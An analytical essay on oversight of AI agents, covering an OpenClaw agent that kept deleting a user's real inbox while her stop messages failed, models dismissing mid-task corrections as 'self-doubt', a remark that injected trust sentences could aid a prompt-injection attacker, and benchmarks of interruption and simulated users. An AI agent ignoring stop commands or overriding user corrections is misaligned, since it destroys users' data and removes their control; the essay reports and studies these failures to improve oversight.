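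OpenClaw's harness could already recognize a stop command, but apparently only if the message was a single expected word. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* replaced a check that listed "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". None of Yue's messages consisted of one of these words alone, which is probably why they failed, though the agent may also have been holding them until the end of its run. The release notes for a test version numbered February 24, the day after her post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new stop phrases, and say that the version also recognizes stop phrases in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The new version still requires the phrase to stand alone, so "stop, that's my real inbox" could again reach the model as an ordinary message.

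Yue noticed the problem and reacted within minutes, but her intervention failed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a different kind of failure from one in which nobody intervenes in time. Yue had no way to pause the agent from her phone that worked whether or not the model followed her instructions. Her attempts to redirect the agent also failed, but she didn't need it to understand a new plan, only to stop. Email services often keep trashed messages for a while, so some of the damage may have been reversible, but it grew with every minute the agent wasn't paused.

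The agent later apologized and saved a rule to its memory requiring explicit approval before it acts. That rule is only more text for the model to follow, like the instruction it had lost. An approval gate in the harness would have blocked the deletions.

### Whether models adapt to a change

A model may not act on a correction even if it arrives in time. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped models partway through their reasoning on math and programming problems and inserted a correction. In one problem, the correction changed a jury's scores to start at 1 instead of 0. Accuracy fell by as much as 60 percent when the correction came late. Roughly 80 percent of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which a model questions the correction and continues with the original problem.

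When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30 percent. When the researchers cut off the reasoning entirely, some models continued it inside the answer, making the answer up to ten times longer.

The researchers reduced self-doubt by adding a few sentences after the correction, in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated the drop in accuracy on the easier math problems and reduced it on the harder ones. In most cases, continuing also took less text in total than starting again. A harness could add similar sentences, but only to messages confirmed to come from the user, because they would help an attacker if attached to an instruction hidden in a web page.

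The models in that experiment used no tools, and most were open models, because commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks, such as shopping and finding routes on a map. A simulated user interrupts each task, by default at 60 percent of the length of an earlier run, to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. The table gives success rates for three of the six models, calculated from the published counts. "Without" means the agent never received the message, though the researchers still judged it against the final request.

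| Model | Added requirement, without | Added requirement, with | Correction, without | Correction, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 4% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 2% | 54% |

All three models used the messages, and most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. When an agent succeeded both with and without an added requirement, it usually took no more actions with the message than without it, which suggests that it had built on its earlier work. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. The agent received the instruction but did not check which of its finished steps still held. It left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route.

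The benchmark can't show how much of the failure the interruption caused, because the comparison runs never received the full request at the start. Zou and colleagues also designed the messages to add information without invalidating earlier progress. A message that moved a staff meeting after the agent had paid a deposit would be a harder test.

Newer models have done better at a related task, in which changes arrive between periods of work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models on 61 software tasks for which a simulated user gave requirements in stages. On average, the models completed 40.3 percent of tasks when given all the requirements at the start, 51.6 percent when given them in stages, and 64.1 percent when the user also reported faults. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 72.1 percent in this last condition.

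Laban and colleagues had found that models do worse when requirements arrive in pieces, but the coding agents may have benefited because each new request gave them another session to test and extend working software. They implemented newly supplied requirements on the first response 77.3 percent of the time, but were much worse at repair. When a stage failed its checks, only 15.4 percent of cases became fully correct within two attempts. Of the requirements that had already passed, 11.4 percent failed a later check. A manager who redirects an agent should therefore check the parts that weren't supposed to change as well as the part that was.

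### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code to examine how people supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, as Blockchain News reports. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does before it returns control to the user.

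These trends are compatible because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while someone using automatic approval has to interrupt. More interruptions could therefore mean that people are supervising differently, but not more closely. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people changing the settings because they prefer more independence.

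The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. But the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki, so many turns end before a user has much time to intervene.

Interruption counts don't measure whether people stopped the right runs. The rate could be 9 percent whether experienced users caught nearly every serious mistake or missed most of them. When a run isn't interrupted, the user may have been watching and satisfied, or may have left the room. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from beginners in more than experience, since those who disliked the agent have probably stopped using it and those who remain may give it harder work. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks, with known errors.

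### Whether agents can redirect people

Directability, as Johnson and colleagues use the term, works in both directions, and agents already interrupt people. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cites the same Anthropic study's finding that Claude Code stops for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. Magentic-UI's developers told their agent to interrupt as little as possible, and only to ask clarifying questions or to get help after other agents had failed. They settled on this rule by trying the system out, because they had no reliable way to measure when the agent should interrupt.

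Most of these interruptions ask the person for direction. An agent can also redirect a person by giving them a reason to change what they are doing, such as "Don't phone the lake hotel yet, because it has just emailed a lower price." *Ten Challenges* called for machines to do this when they negotiate goals. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) similarly proposes that agents identify the points where a task could go different ways and show the user those choices. In its view, current coding agents weakly support steerability, the ability to offer and respond to such control throughout a task.

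Agents can probably redirect people usefully when the agent knows something the person doesn't, but the tests of interruption measure only whether the agent adapts to the user, not whether users make better decisions after an agent objects. When a manager pauses an agent, the pause should take effect whatever the agent's reasons for continuing, while an agent's objection should at most delay its own next action.

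The self-doubt that Wu and colleagues found would have been less harmful if the models had raised their doubts with the user instead of settling them alone. If the manager asks to move the meeting to October 20 and the hotel won't transfer the $4,500 deposit, the agent should report the loss before it changes anything, then make the change if the manager still wants the new date.

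## Testing the person and the agent together

An agent that adapts well to a new date is of little use if the office manager never notices that the old date was wrong. Most tests of agents leave out the person and count the tasks the agent completes alone.

Suppose an agent gets a proportion *a* of its tasks right by itself. The person working with it corrects a proportion *r* of its wrong results and spoils a proportion *s* of its right ones. The team's success rate is then:

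*a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

The agent that scores higher when tested alone can still make for a worse team. If an agent is right 90 percent of the time, and its user corrects a tenth of its errors and spoils none of its good work, the team scores 91 percent. If another agent is right 80 percent of the time, but its user corrects 70 percent of its errors and spoils 2 percent of its good work, the team scores 92.4 percent. People do spoil good work. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, for example, users made perfect plans worse by editing them.

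### What teaming studies measured

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested nurses and AI together. Woods had also worked on *Ten Challenges*. The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses who took part judged how likely patients under remote monitoring were to need urgent care. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent, but inaccurate ones sharply reduced it.

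In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey and colleagues warn that average gains can hide rare but severe failures. If an agent slightly improves 99 staff meetings but leaves 30 people without beds at the hundredth, the average may still rise. They also cite a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since then, but the result is a good reason to time people instead of asking them how fast they worked.

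Teaming researchers therefore measured several things besides the joint result. The pooled experiments on automation measured workload, situation awareness and performance after a breakdown. Other studies looked at whether people's trust matched the machine's reliability, an idea that *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* traces to Lee and See. A team can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, the manager may get a good hotel with little effort but not know what the agent has paid for.

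### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, a test that includes a user, to find which of their five levels of autonomy an agent belongs to. The tester first chooses a success rate, *T*, that counts as passing.

1. The agent does all the tasks without help. If it reaches *T*, it is at L5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, as at L4.
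3. If it still falls short, the user does more in each round, first giving feedback and preferences (L3), then sharing the work (L2), then directing it (L1).
4. The user records what they did. When the agent reaches *T*, the tester compares this record with the descriptions of the levels to determine the agent's level.

Suppose *T* is 80 percent and the agent has to arrange 50 test meetings. It arranges 28 alone, 31 with approvals, and 42 when the user also answers its questions. Only the last result, 84 percent, is above *T*, so the agent is at L3. But with only 50 meetings, the 95 percent interval for that result runs from about 71 to 92 percent, so a second test might well place the agent at L2.

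Testing an L1 agent takes five rounds, which is expensive. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then giving less help if the agent passes and more if it fails. A human user would also get to know the tasks from one round to the next, so each round would need new people or new tasks. Even then, the procedure would show the least help an agent needs, but not whether busy people would give it well.

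Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. Mozannar and colleagues had tested Magentic-UI in a similar way with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that have known answers and may require web searches, files or code. Magentic-UI ran on GPT-4o in all three conditions.

| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
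|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The simulated user with the written plans raised the number of completed tasks from about 49 to 84, and the agent rarely had to ask for help. But this user also supplied the final answer whenever Magentic-UI failed to give one, which happened in 18 percent of tasks in this condition, or about 29. Those answers could account for most of the 35 extra successes. The written plans also often contained the correct answer, which the simulated user revealed in 6 percent of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself, even though Mozannar and colleagues had told it not to. The experiment shows that information from a user can help, but the increase in completed tasks is a poor estimate of the benefit of good teamwork.

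### Tests in which both parties act

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a user and an agent work together in a shared workspace, without taking turns, to plan a trip, write the related-work section of a paper or analyze a table of data. The researchers tried it with simulated users and then with 99 real people, who completed 150 sessions.

Teams of an agent and a simulated user often ran out of steps before finishing, but produced better work when they did finish. On travel planning, GPT-4o working alone delivered 87.3 percent of its plans, with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. The team with the best version of the collaborative agent delivered 73.5 percent, with an average quality of 0.667. If an undelivered plan counts as zero, the agent alone scores 0.52 and the team 0.49, but the team scores higher when the agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

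Real people finished every session. The results they produced with the agent beat those of the agent working alone in 86 percent of comparisons for travel, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for related work. But the agent working alone had only the opening request, while people could add preferences along the way. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the comparison can't show whether the agent helped the people.

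Shao and colleagues also recorded how the collaboration went wrong. The agent lost track of the situation in 40 percent of real sessions, and communication failed in 65 percent, for instance because the agent did not report its progress. The models tested date from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date, but few benchmarks record such failures.

τ²-bench, a test of technical support, gives both parties tools that the other lacks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe an agent that can switch on roaming for a customer's line and a simulated customer who can turn off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The agent has to tell the customer what to check and change. Software then tests whether the phone works.

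When the test launched, GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the phone tasks, o4-mini 42 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 percent. GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points better and o4-mini 25 points better when the agent controlled the phone itself, so much of the difficulty lay in working through another party. Current models have nearly eliminated that difficulty on this test. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* gives a top score of 99.1 percent, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9 percent.

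These scores are for agents working with a cooperative program. Barres and colleagues made their simulated customer more reliable by limiting what it could do. The customer made mistakes in 16 percent of the phone conversations they checked, compared with 40 percent in the older retail tasks. An agent's score can also change depending on which model plays the customer. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects results, lists one agent at 92.3 percent with GPT-5.1 as the customer and 65.1 percent with GPT-4.1, while another agent's score hardly changed.

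### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. They then tested the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

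Most simulated users made the agent's job easier. They gave all the details at once, while people tended to start with something like "I need help with a return". GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15 percent for people, and it rarely wrote a short message. More capable models were not consistently more realistic. Telling one model to behave more like the people observed in the study improved some of its habits, but it resembled them less overall.

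People also disagreed with the benchmark about what counted as success. They judged 70.6 percent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33 percent of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. An exact check of the final records can reject an acceptable alternative, or overlook that a customer who got the right refund had a miserable conversation.

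Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct results from simulated users, because they can overstate an agent's success on some tasks and understate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39 percent of US participants. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8 percent. Some of the second gap may be due to chance, because an agent will tend to do better on a new attempt at tasks chosen because it failed them five times in a row.

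The agent also served some people worse than others, which testing with a single simulated user would not show. It succeeded with 50.6 percent of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent.

Simulated users may also mislead designers about which features matter. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of 290 people. The conversations were job negotiations and exchanges in which the AI had a reason to hide something. In the simulations, the user's personality strongly influenced the results. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered much more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. Only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness,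 so the human study had little chance of detecting that trait's effect. Still, a designer who tested a display of the agent's reasoning only on simulated users might wrongly conclude that it made little difference.

None of these simulated users had other work to do or grew tired of approving requests. A model that reads every request afresh would not become less careful over a session the way Anthropic's testers did. A researcher could program a simulated user to approve 20 percent of requests without reading them, but the result would then depend on the rate the researcher chose.

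Trust is similarly hard to simulate. One person in Mozannar and colleagues' study noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official site but trusted it anyway. Another saw that it had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. The first person's trust was misplaced, while the second person's decision may have been a sensible use of time. To tell these cases apart, a simulated user would have to know how much each mistake mattered to the person.

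### An experiment with real teams

Tests in real work are still scarce. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in live conditions.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran one of the largest controlled experiments on joint work. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad.

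People working with the agent each produced 50 percent more ads than people working with another person. A pair of people produced about a third more ads than one person with an agent, but with twice the labor. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' ads higher for text and lower for images. Those teams' ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they were displayed almost five million times. Overall, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

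Working with an agent also led people to send 56 percent more messages than people with human partners did, and to make 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text. Small talk was associated with higher productivity in human pairs but lower productivity with an agent. People chose how to communicate, so this doesn't prove that small talk slowed them down.

The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it compares an agent partner with a human partner but not with no partner. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* calls for that comparison in medicine, between physicians with AI and physicians without it. Ju and Aral also planted no errors, and a bad advertisement costs its maker little, so their results don't indicate whether people would catch an agent about to waste $4,500.

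### A minimum test for the staff meeting

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied the risk of following bad advice by putting physicians in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an AI system that recommended treatments. The office manager's company could use a similar method by connecting its agent to imitation hotel and rail sites, with a card that can't spend real money.

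Simulated users should go first. A few hundred simulated meetings would reveal software faults, such as an approval gate that lets a payment through. Then 30 managers would each arrange three similar meetings on different days, while also answering their usual email:

- In random order, they arrange one meeting by hand and one with the agent working normally.
- Last, they arrange one with an agent that makes a planted error.

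The testers could plant the error by making the agent treat the $20,000 budget as excluding travel. After several harmless requests, the agent would ask to pay a hotel deposit and mention that the train tickets will go on a separate account, so a manager who reads the request can catch the mistake. Unlike the people in the 48-person experiment on intermediate checks, each manager would get only one planted error, because someone who has found one will look for more.

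The testers should also run the agent alone on the same meetings, to see whether the manager's involvement improves the result. They would measure five things:

| Measure | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Joint performance | Check the dates, beds and total cost of every meeting | The team does no better than the manager or the agent alone |
| Workload | Time the manager's own work and ask how hard it was | Checking the agent takes as long as doing the job |
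| Situation awareness | Hide the screen once, without warning, and ask what the agent has paid for and will do next | The manager can't name a payment they approved |
| Trust that matches reliability | Compare approvals of correct and incorrect requests | The manager approves both equally often |
| Recovery | Once the manager knows about the error, time the return to a sound plan and count the money lost | The manager has to start again |

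Thirty managers are too few for a precise result. If 12 of them caught the error, the catch rate would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 25 to 58 percent. Even so, that result would be enough to show that the company can't rely on the approval gate to protect its budget. The testers should choose a passing score in advance, such as 27 of 30. If the managers score lower, the company could have the harness add up hotel and travel costs and block any payment that would take the total over $20,000. The next test would need new managers, because the first 30 would know what to look for.

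## Tracing where an agent design got its teaming ideas

Many agent features resemble ideas in teaming research, but that is weak evidence of borrowing, because people who face the same problem often arrive at similar solutions. Testing an approval gate with 30 managers can show whether it protects the budget, but not where its designers got the idea. Reference lists are better evidence of borrowing, though they can also mislead.

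### How to judge a single case

The following procedure checks one feature of one agent at a time:

1. Describe what the feature does in plain words, without the vocabulary of either field. An approval gate, for example, means that the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person agrees.
2. Find the earliest statement of that function in teaming research. For the gate, this is level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, from 1978.
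3. Read the agent paper's whole reference list, and check what the text uses each relevant work for.
4. Look up the works that the paper cites for the function instead, and search their reference lists for the older work.
5. Assign the case to one of four categories.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct citation | The paper cites the teaming work for this function |
| Indirect descent | The paper cites something else that drew on the teaming work |
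| Unattributed reappearance | The agent has the function, but no known trail of citations leads back to the teaming work |
| Absence | The agent does not have the function |

The wording of the function in the first step can determine the result. A function as broad as "people supervise machines" will match something from the 1970s for almost any agent, while one as narrow as "a pop-up with an Approve button" will match nothing. A finding of unattributed reappearance is always provisional, because the cited papers' own references may reveal a link. It does not prove that anyone invented the idea independently.

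### Levels of autonomy

Like the older scales, the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose grade how far a system acts without a person, but their 44 references include neither Sheridan and Verplank nor Parasuraman and colleagues. They take their definition of autonomy from robotics, citing a 2005 textbook by George Bekey and a 2024 taxonomy of robot autonomy by Kim, Anthis and Sebo. They credit "Levels of AGI", a 2024 proposal for grading progress toward artificial general intelligence, with the idea of defining autonomy from the human side. They also disagree with it, arguing that a highly capable agent can be useful at any level of autonomy, not only the higher ones.

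If either the robot taxonomy or "Levels of AGI" draws on the older scales, the five levels descend from those scales indirectly. Until someone establishes such a link, the case is an unattributed reappearance.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues brought the old and new scales back together in a short history of autonomy levels, which runs from Sheridan and Verplank through Parasuraman and colleagues and the SAE levels of driving automation to "Levels of AGI". They then adopted Feng and colleagues' five levels for their own risk framework. The direct citations let readers of the risk framework find the older scales, but they don't show how Feng and colleagues arrived at their levels. Liu and colleagues also call "Levels of AGI" analogous to the older scales, but a later author's analogy is not evidence that it was derived from them.

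### Three results for one system

Magentic-UI shows why the procedure has to judge functions rather than whole papers. Its reference list has 116 entries, and three of its features have different origins.

Mozannar and colleagues cite OpenAI's Deep Research, GitHub's Copilot Workspace and Cocoa where they explain co-planning. Their reference list also includes Grosz and Kraus's work on SharedPlans and a 2001 paper by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies how much it does by itself. But they cite both in a string of 20 works that supports one sentence, about building the system from several agents so that it is easy to extend. For co-planning, SharedPlans is therefore an unattributed reappearance, although a search of the reference list for "Grosz" would suggest a direct citation.

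The idea of common ground has a clearer history. Mozannar and colleagues designed Magentic-UI around the communication challenges that Bansal and colleagues had listed, and they suggest that an early plan can reveal a lack of common ground between user and agent. Bansal and colleagues cite Clark and Brennan, whose link to Magentic-UI is therefore indirect. Clark and Brennan studied conversation, so agent designers could have picked up the idea without getting it from research on automation.

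The third feature is a gallery of saved plans. After a task, the user can press "Learn Plan", and Magentic-UI turns the record of the run into a plan that the user can edit and run again. An office manager could reuse this year's plan for next year's staff meeting. The gallery works much like the Playbook, in which an operator called a prepared plan by name, although designers wrote those plans in advance rather than deriving them from completed runs. The reference list includes neither Miller nor Parasuraman, so this is another teaming idea that reappears without attribution.

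### Descent through mixed-initiative interfaces

Agent designers often cite a different tradition, human-computer interaction. In the 1990s, researchers in that field debated whether people should operate software directly or hand work to software agents. Zhou and colleagues, who study the timing of checks, place their work in this debate. They cite Pattie Maes on agents that reduce work and information overload, Henry Lieberman on autonomous interface agents, and a published debate between Maes and Ben Shneiderman. Feng and colleagues also cite Maes and Lieberman for their early visions of what agents might do.

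Horvitz's 1999 paper offered a way to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the lead, and LookOut calculated when the software should do so. Zhou and colleagues credit Horvitz for this calculation, which covers single decisions.

To handle long tasks, Zhou and colleagues turned to reliability engineering, whose researchers have studied maintenance schedules since at least 1960 for systems such as railway tracks, drains and factories. Inspecting a track takes labor, but repairing it after a failure usually costs more, so engineers look for the inspection interval with the lowest total cost. Zhou and colleagues treat the agent's mistakes as the failures and the user's time as the inspection labor.

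This background explains how their method could control the effort spent on coordination, as Klein and colleagues had asked, even though the paper doesn't cite them. Under the procedure, this counts as an unattributed reappearance, though the idea has well-documented sources in other fields.

The mixed-initiative tradition also continued at Microsoft. In 2019 a group led by Saleema Amershi published guidelines for human-AI interaction, which advise designers, for example, to make clear what a system can do and to make it easy to correct. Amershi and Horvitz then helped write Bansal and colleagues' list of challenges. Amershi is also an author of the Magentic-UI paper, which cites neither the guidelines nor Horvitz's 1999 article. Since Amershi knew of the guidelines, their omission can't be due to ignorance.

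The two traditions sometimes studied the same problem under different names. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Cockburn and colleagues, which found that people overuse bad assistance and underuse good assistance. Teaming researchers would call this over-trust and under-reliance. Zhou and colleagues also credit David Tennenhouse with observing in 2000 that people were moving from taking part in every step to supervising. Sheridan and Verplank's scale had already covered that range in 1978.

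Zhou and colleagues do cite human factors research on one point, their warning that impressive benchmark results could lead users to stop checking an agent. They directly cite Parasuraman and Manzey's review of complacency and Lee and See's work on trust in automation, but these citations appear in the discussion and did not shape the formula.

Their method also leaves out Klein and colleagues' idea that a machine should detect when the operator has begun to hurry. It schedules checks based on the agent's reliability and typical times for each operation, so the schedule stays the same however the user behaves.

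### Two papers on "human-agent systems"

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) review systems in which people give an agent information, feedback or direction while it works, in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, which they describe as the first survey on the subject. Their history runs from ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot, through Siri to ChatGPT. It doesn't mention cockpit automation, although a survey of agents that work with people might be expected to connect language-model agents with human-autonomy teaming.

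They divide collaboration into four kinds, and their sources for these come from far outside human factors:

| Kind of collaboration | Source |
|---|---|
| Delegation | A 1991 book on delegation from political science |
| Supervision | A 1982 article in *The Counseling Psychologist* |
| Cooperation | A 2013 review of human cooperation |
| Coordination | A 1990 article in *American Psychologist* |

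The reference list includes recent teaming research, such as a 2023 study of how people perceive agents that adapt their autonomy, but no work by Sheridan, Parasuraman, Klein, Johnson or Endsley. Schelble and McNeese, who had worked on the definition of human-autonomy teaming, co-wrote the 2023 study, so a reader could probably reach the older literature through it.

Much of the same group wrote *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper arguing that developers should put systems that work with people ahead of fully autonomous ones, and should treat agents as "active teammates". Its 108 references include a 2025 survey of human-machine teaming, cited on measuring people's effort, and a review of trust in human-robot interaction, but no classic paper on teaming or automation. It cites a 2025 study of design work, instead of Endsley, for the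 term "situational awareness".

When they reply to objections, they use a formula for the value of an agent system:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a successful task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of people's involvement and C_e is the cost of errors. Suppose a well-arranged staff meeting is worth $3,000. An agent working almost alone succeeds 80 percent of the time, takes $50 of the manager's time and causes an average of $900 in errors, so U is $1,450. If regular checks raise the success rate to 95 percent, take $200 of the manager's time and cut the average cost of errors to $225, U is $2,425. The best amount of involvement is the amount that maximizes U, and Zou and colleagues expect it to decline as AI improves.

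Parasuraman and colleagues addressed the same question in 2000, but separately for each stage of a task. The manager can't tell from a single amount of involvement whether to take part in searching for hotels or in paying for one. The prediction also leaves out the lumberjack effect, which could make a less involved manager worse at catching the errors that remain. The formula could include this effect, since both the success rate and the harm from errors can vary with involvement, but the position paper doesn't discuss it.

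### The results together

| Work | Function | Earlier statement | What the work cites for it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Grading autonomy | Sheridan and Verplank | Robot taxonomy, "Levels of AGI" | Unattributed reappearance, so far |
| Liu and colleagues | Grading autonomy | Sheridan and Verplank | Sheridan and Verplank, Parasuraman and colleagues | Direct citation |
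| Mozannar and colleagues | Agreeing a plan | SharedPlans | Recent agents, including Cocoa | Unattributed reappearance, so far |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Common ground | Clark and Brennan | Bansal and colleagues | Indirect descent |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Reusing a saved plan | Playbook | No work by Miller or Parasuraman | Unattributed reappearance |
| Zhou and colleagues | Limiting the cost of checks | Klein and colleagues | Horvitz, reliability engineering | Unattributed reappearance |
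| Zhou and colleagues | Warning of complacency | Parasuraman and Manzey | Parasuraman and Manzey | Direct citation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Reading the user's pace | Klein and colleagues | – | Absence |
| Zou and colleagues, survey | Delegating to a machine | Playbook | Political science | Unattributed reappearance |
| Zou and colleagues, position paper | Choosing how far to involve people | Parasuraman and colleagues | No classic work on automation | Unattributed reappearance |

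### What the missing citations cost

None of these papers reports that its authors missed the older work and had to rediscover one of its findings. Any harm from missing that work has to be inferred from the papers' arguments, and the clearest possible examples are in the two papers on human-agent systems.

In Zou and colleagues' survey, delegation means the agent follows instructions given at the start and does not adapt to the situation. Delegation in the Playbook was more flexible because the software worked out whatever the operator left open. A designer who relied on the survey's definition might think an agent can adapt only under close supervision.

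Both papers also criticize evaluations of agents for having no standard measure of the burden on people. This is fair for most agent benchmarks, but human factors researchers routinely measured workload. In 12 of the 18 pooled experiments on automation, for example, participants rated their own workload. Researchers who knew that literature could have started from its measures instead of calling for new ones.

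It is harder to judge how much Magentic-UI lost by not drawing on earlier work. Mozannar and colleagues decided by trial and error when the agent should interrupt the user, although Horvitz had published a calculation for this kind of choice and they cited the paper on adjustable autonomy. Those works might not have helped much, since Horvitz's system, LookOut, had to consider only one goal.

Agent designers can also benefit from borrowing ideas from outside teaming research. Johnson and colleagues had complained that engineers found it hard to build systems from lists of teaming requirements. Zhou and colleagues took a problem from reliability engineering that they could solve numerically, and the resulting checks saved people time.

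### From cases to a rate

These six works can't show how often agent designers use teaming research, because they were chosen for dealing with people working alongside agents. The two papers by Zou, Huang and colleagues also share so many authors that they are closer to one case than two. Influences on product teams are even harder to trace, because documentation for a feature such as plan mode rarely cites anything. A survey's reference list depends on what its authors had room for and thought relevant, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may omit interdisciplinary research.

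To estimate how often agent papers cite teaming research for a function they share with it, researchers would need to draw agent papers at random, define the functions before reading the papers, and have two people classify each case independently. The work would be manageable, since Zou and colleagues sorted 61 papers by features such as the type of feedback people give and whether people and agents take turns. If 10 of 61 papers did so, the estimated rate would be 16 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 9 to 28 percent. The researchers should separately count string citations, which list several works together. Otherwise, Magentic-UI's mention of SharedPlans would raise the rate even though SharedPlans did not influence its co-planning.

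## Checking which teaming assumptions fail for open-ended agents

A teaming idea may be of little use to designers if it relies on an assumption that isn't true of LLM agents. Researchers developed most of these ideas for autopilots, route planners and uncrewed vehicles, and took some features of those systems for granted. The table compares five of these assumptions with the agent arranging the staff meeting.

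| Assumption | In the older systems | In the staff meeting |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has a bounded set of actions | NASA's ground station monitored and rerouted aircraft | With a browser and a company card, the agent can do nearly anything a website allows |
| The task has a known structure | The Playbook's airfield mission always had an approach, an attack and a return | A different venue can call for different steps |
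| The partner's behavior stays stable | The machine's rules stayed the same until someone deliberately changed them | The vendor may replace the model between one booking and the next |
| Displays report the machine's real state | NASA's route planner displayed factors it really used | The model writes its own explanations |
| One person follows a few machines | A pilot supervised one autopilot | The manager may have agents working on ten other jobs |

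A harness can restore some of the bounds on an agent's actions by blocking tools. But the office manager wants the agent to handle unfamiliar hotel websites, so nobody can list its actions in advance. Task structure is less of a problem, since most staff meetings need dates, a venue, beds and travel, and a plan preview gives each run a structure. However, the same model writes the plan and carries it out, and the structure can change halfway through.

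Displaying an agent's confidence is a problem because a model's stated confidence can be as unreliable as its stated reasons. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents repeatedly on questions that required facts from several documents, and asked three of the models after each run how sure they were. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their answers scored between 0.48 and 0.55 at separating failures from successes. The amount of disagreement between repeated runs scored between 0.65 and 0.74. Disagreement would be a better gauge to display, but measuring it requires repeated runs, and an agent can't repeat an action like paying a deposit just to see whether the runs agree.

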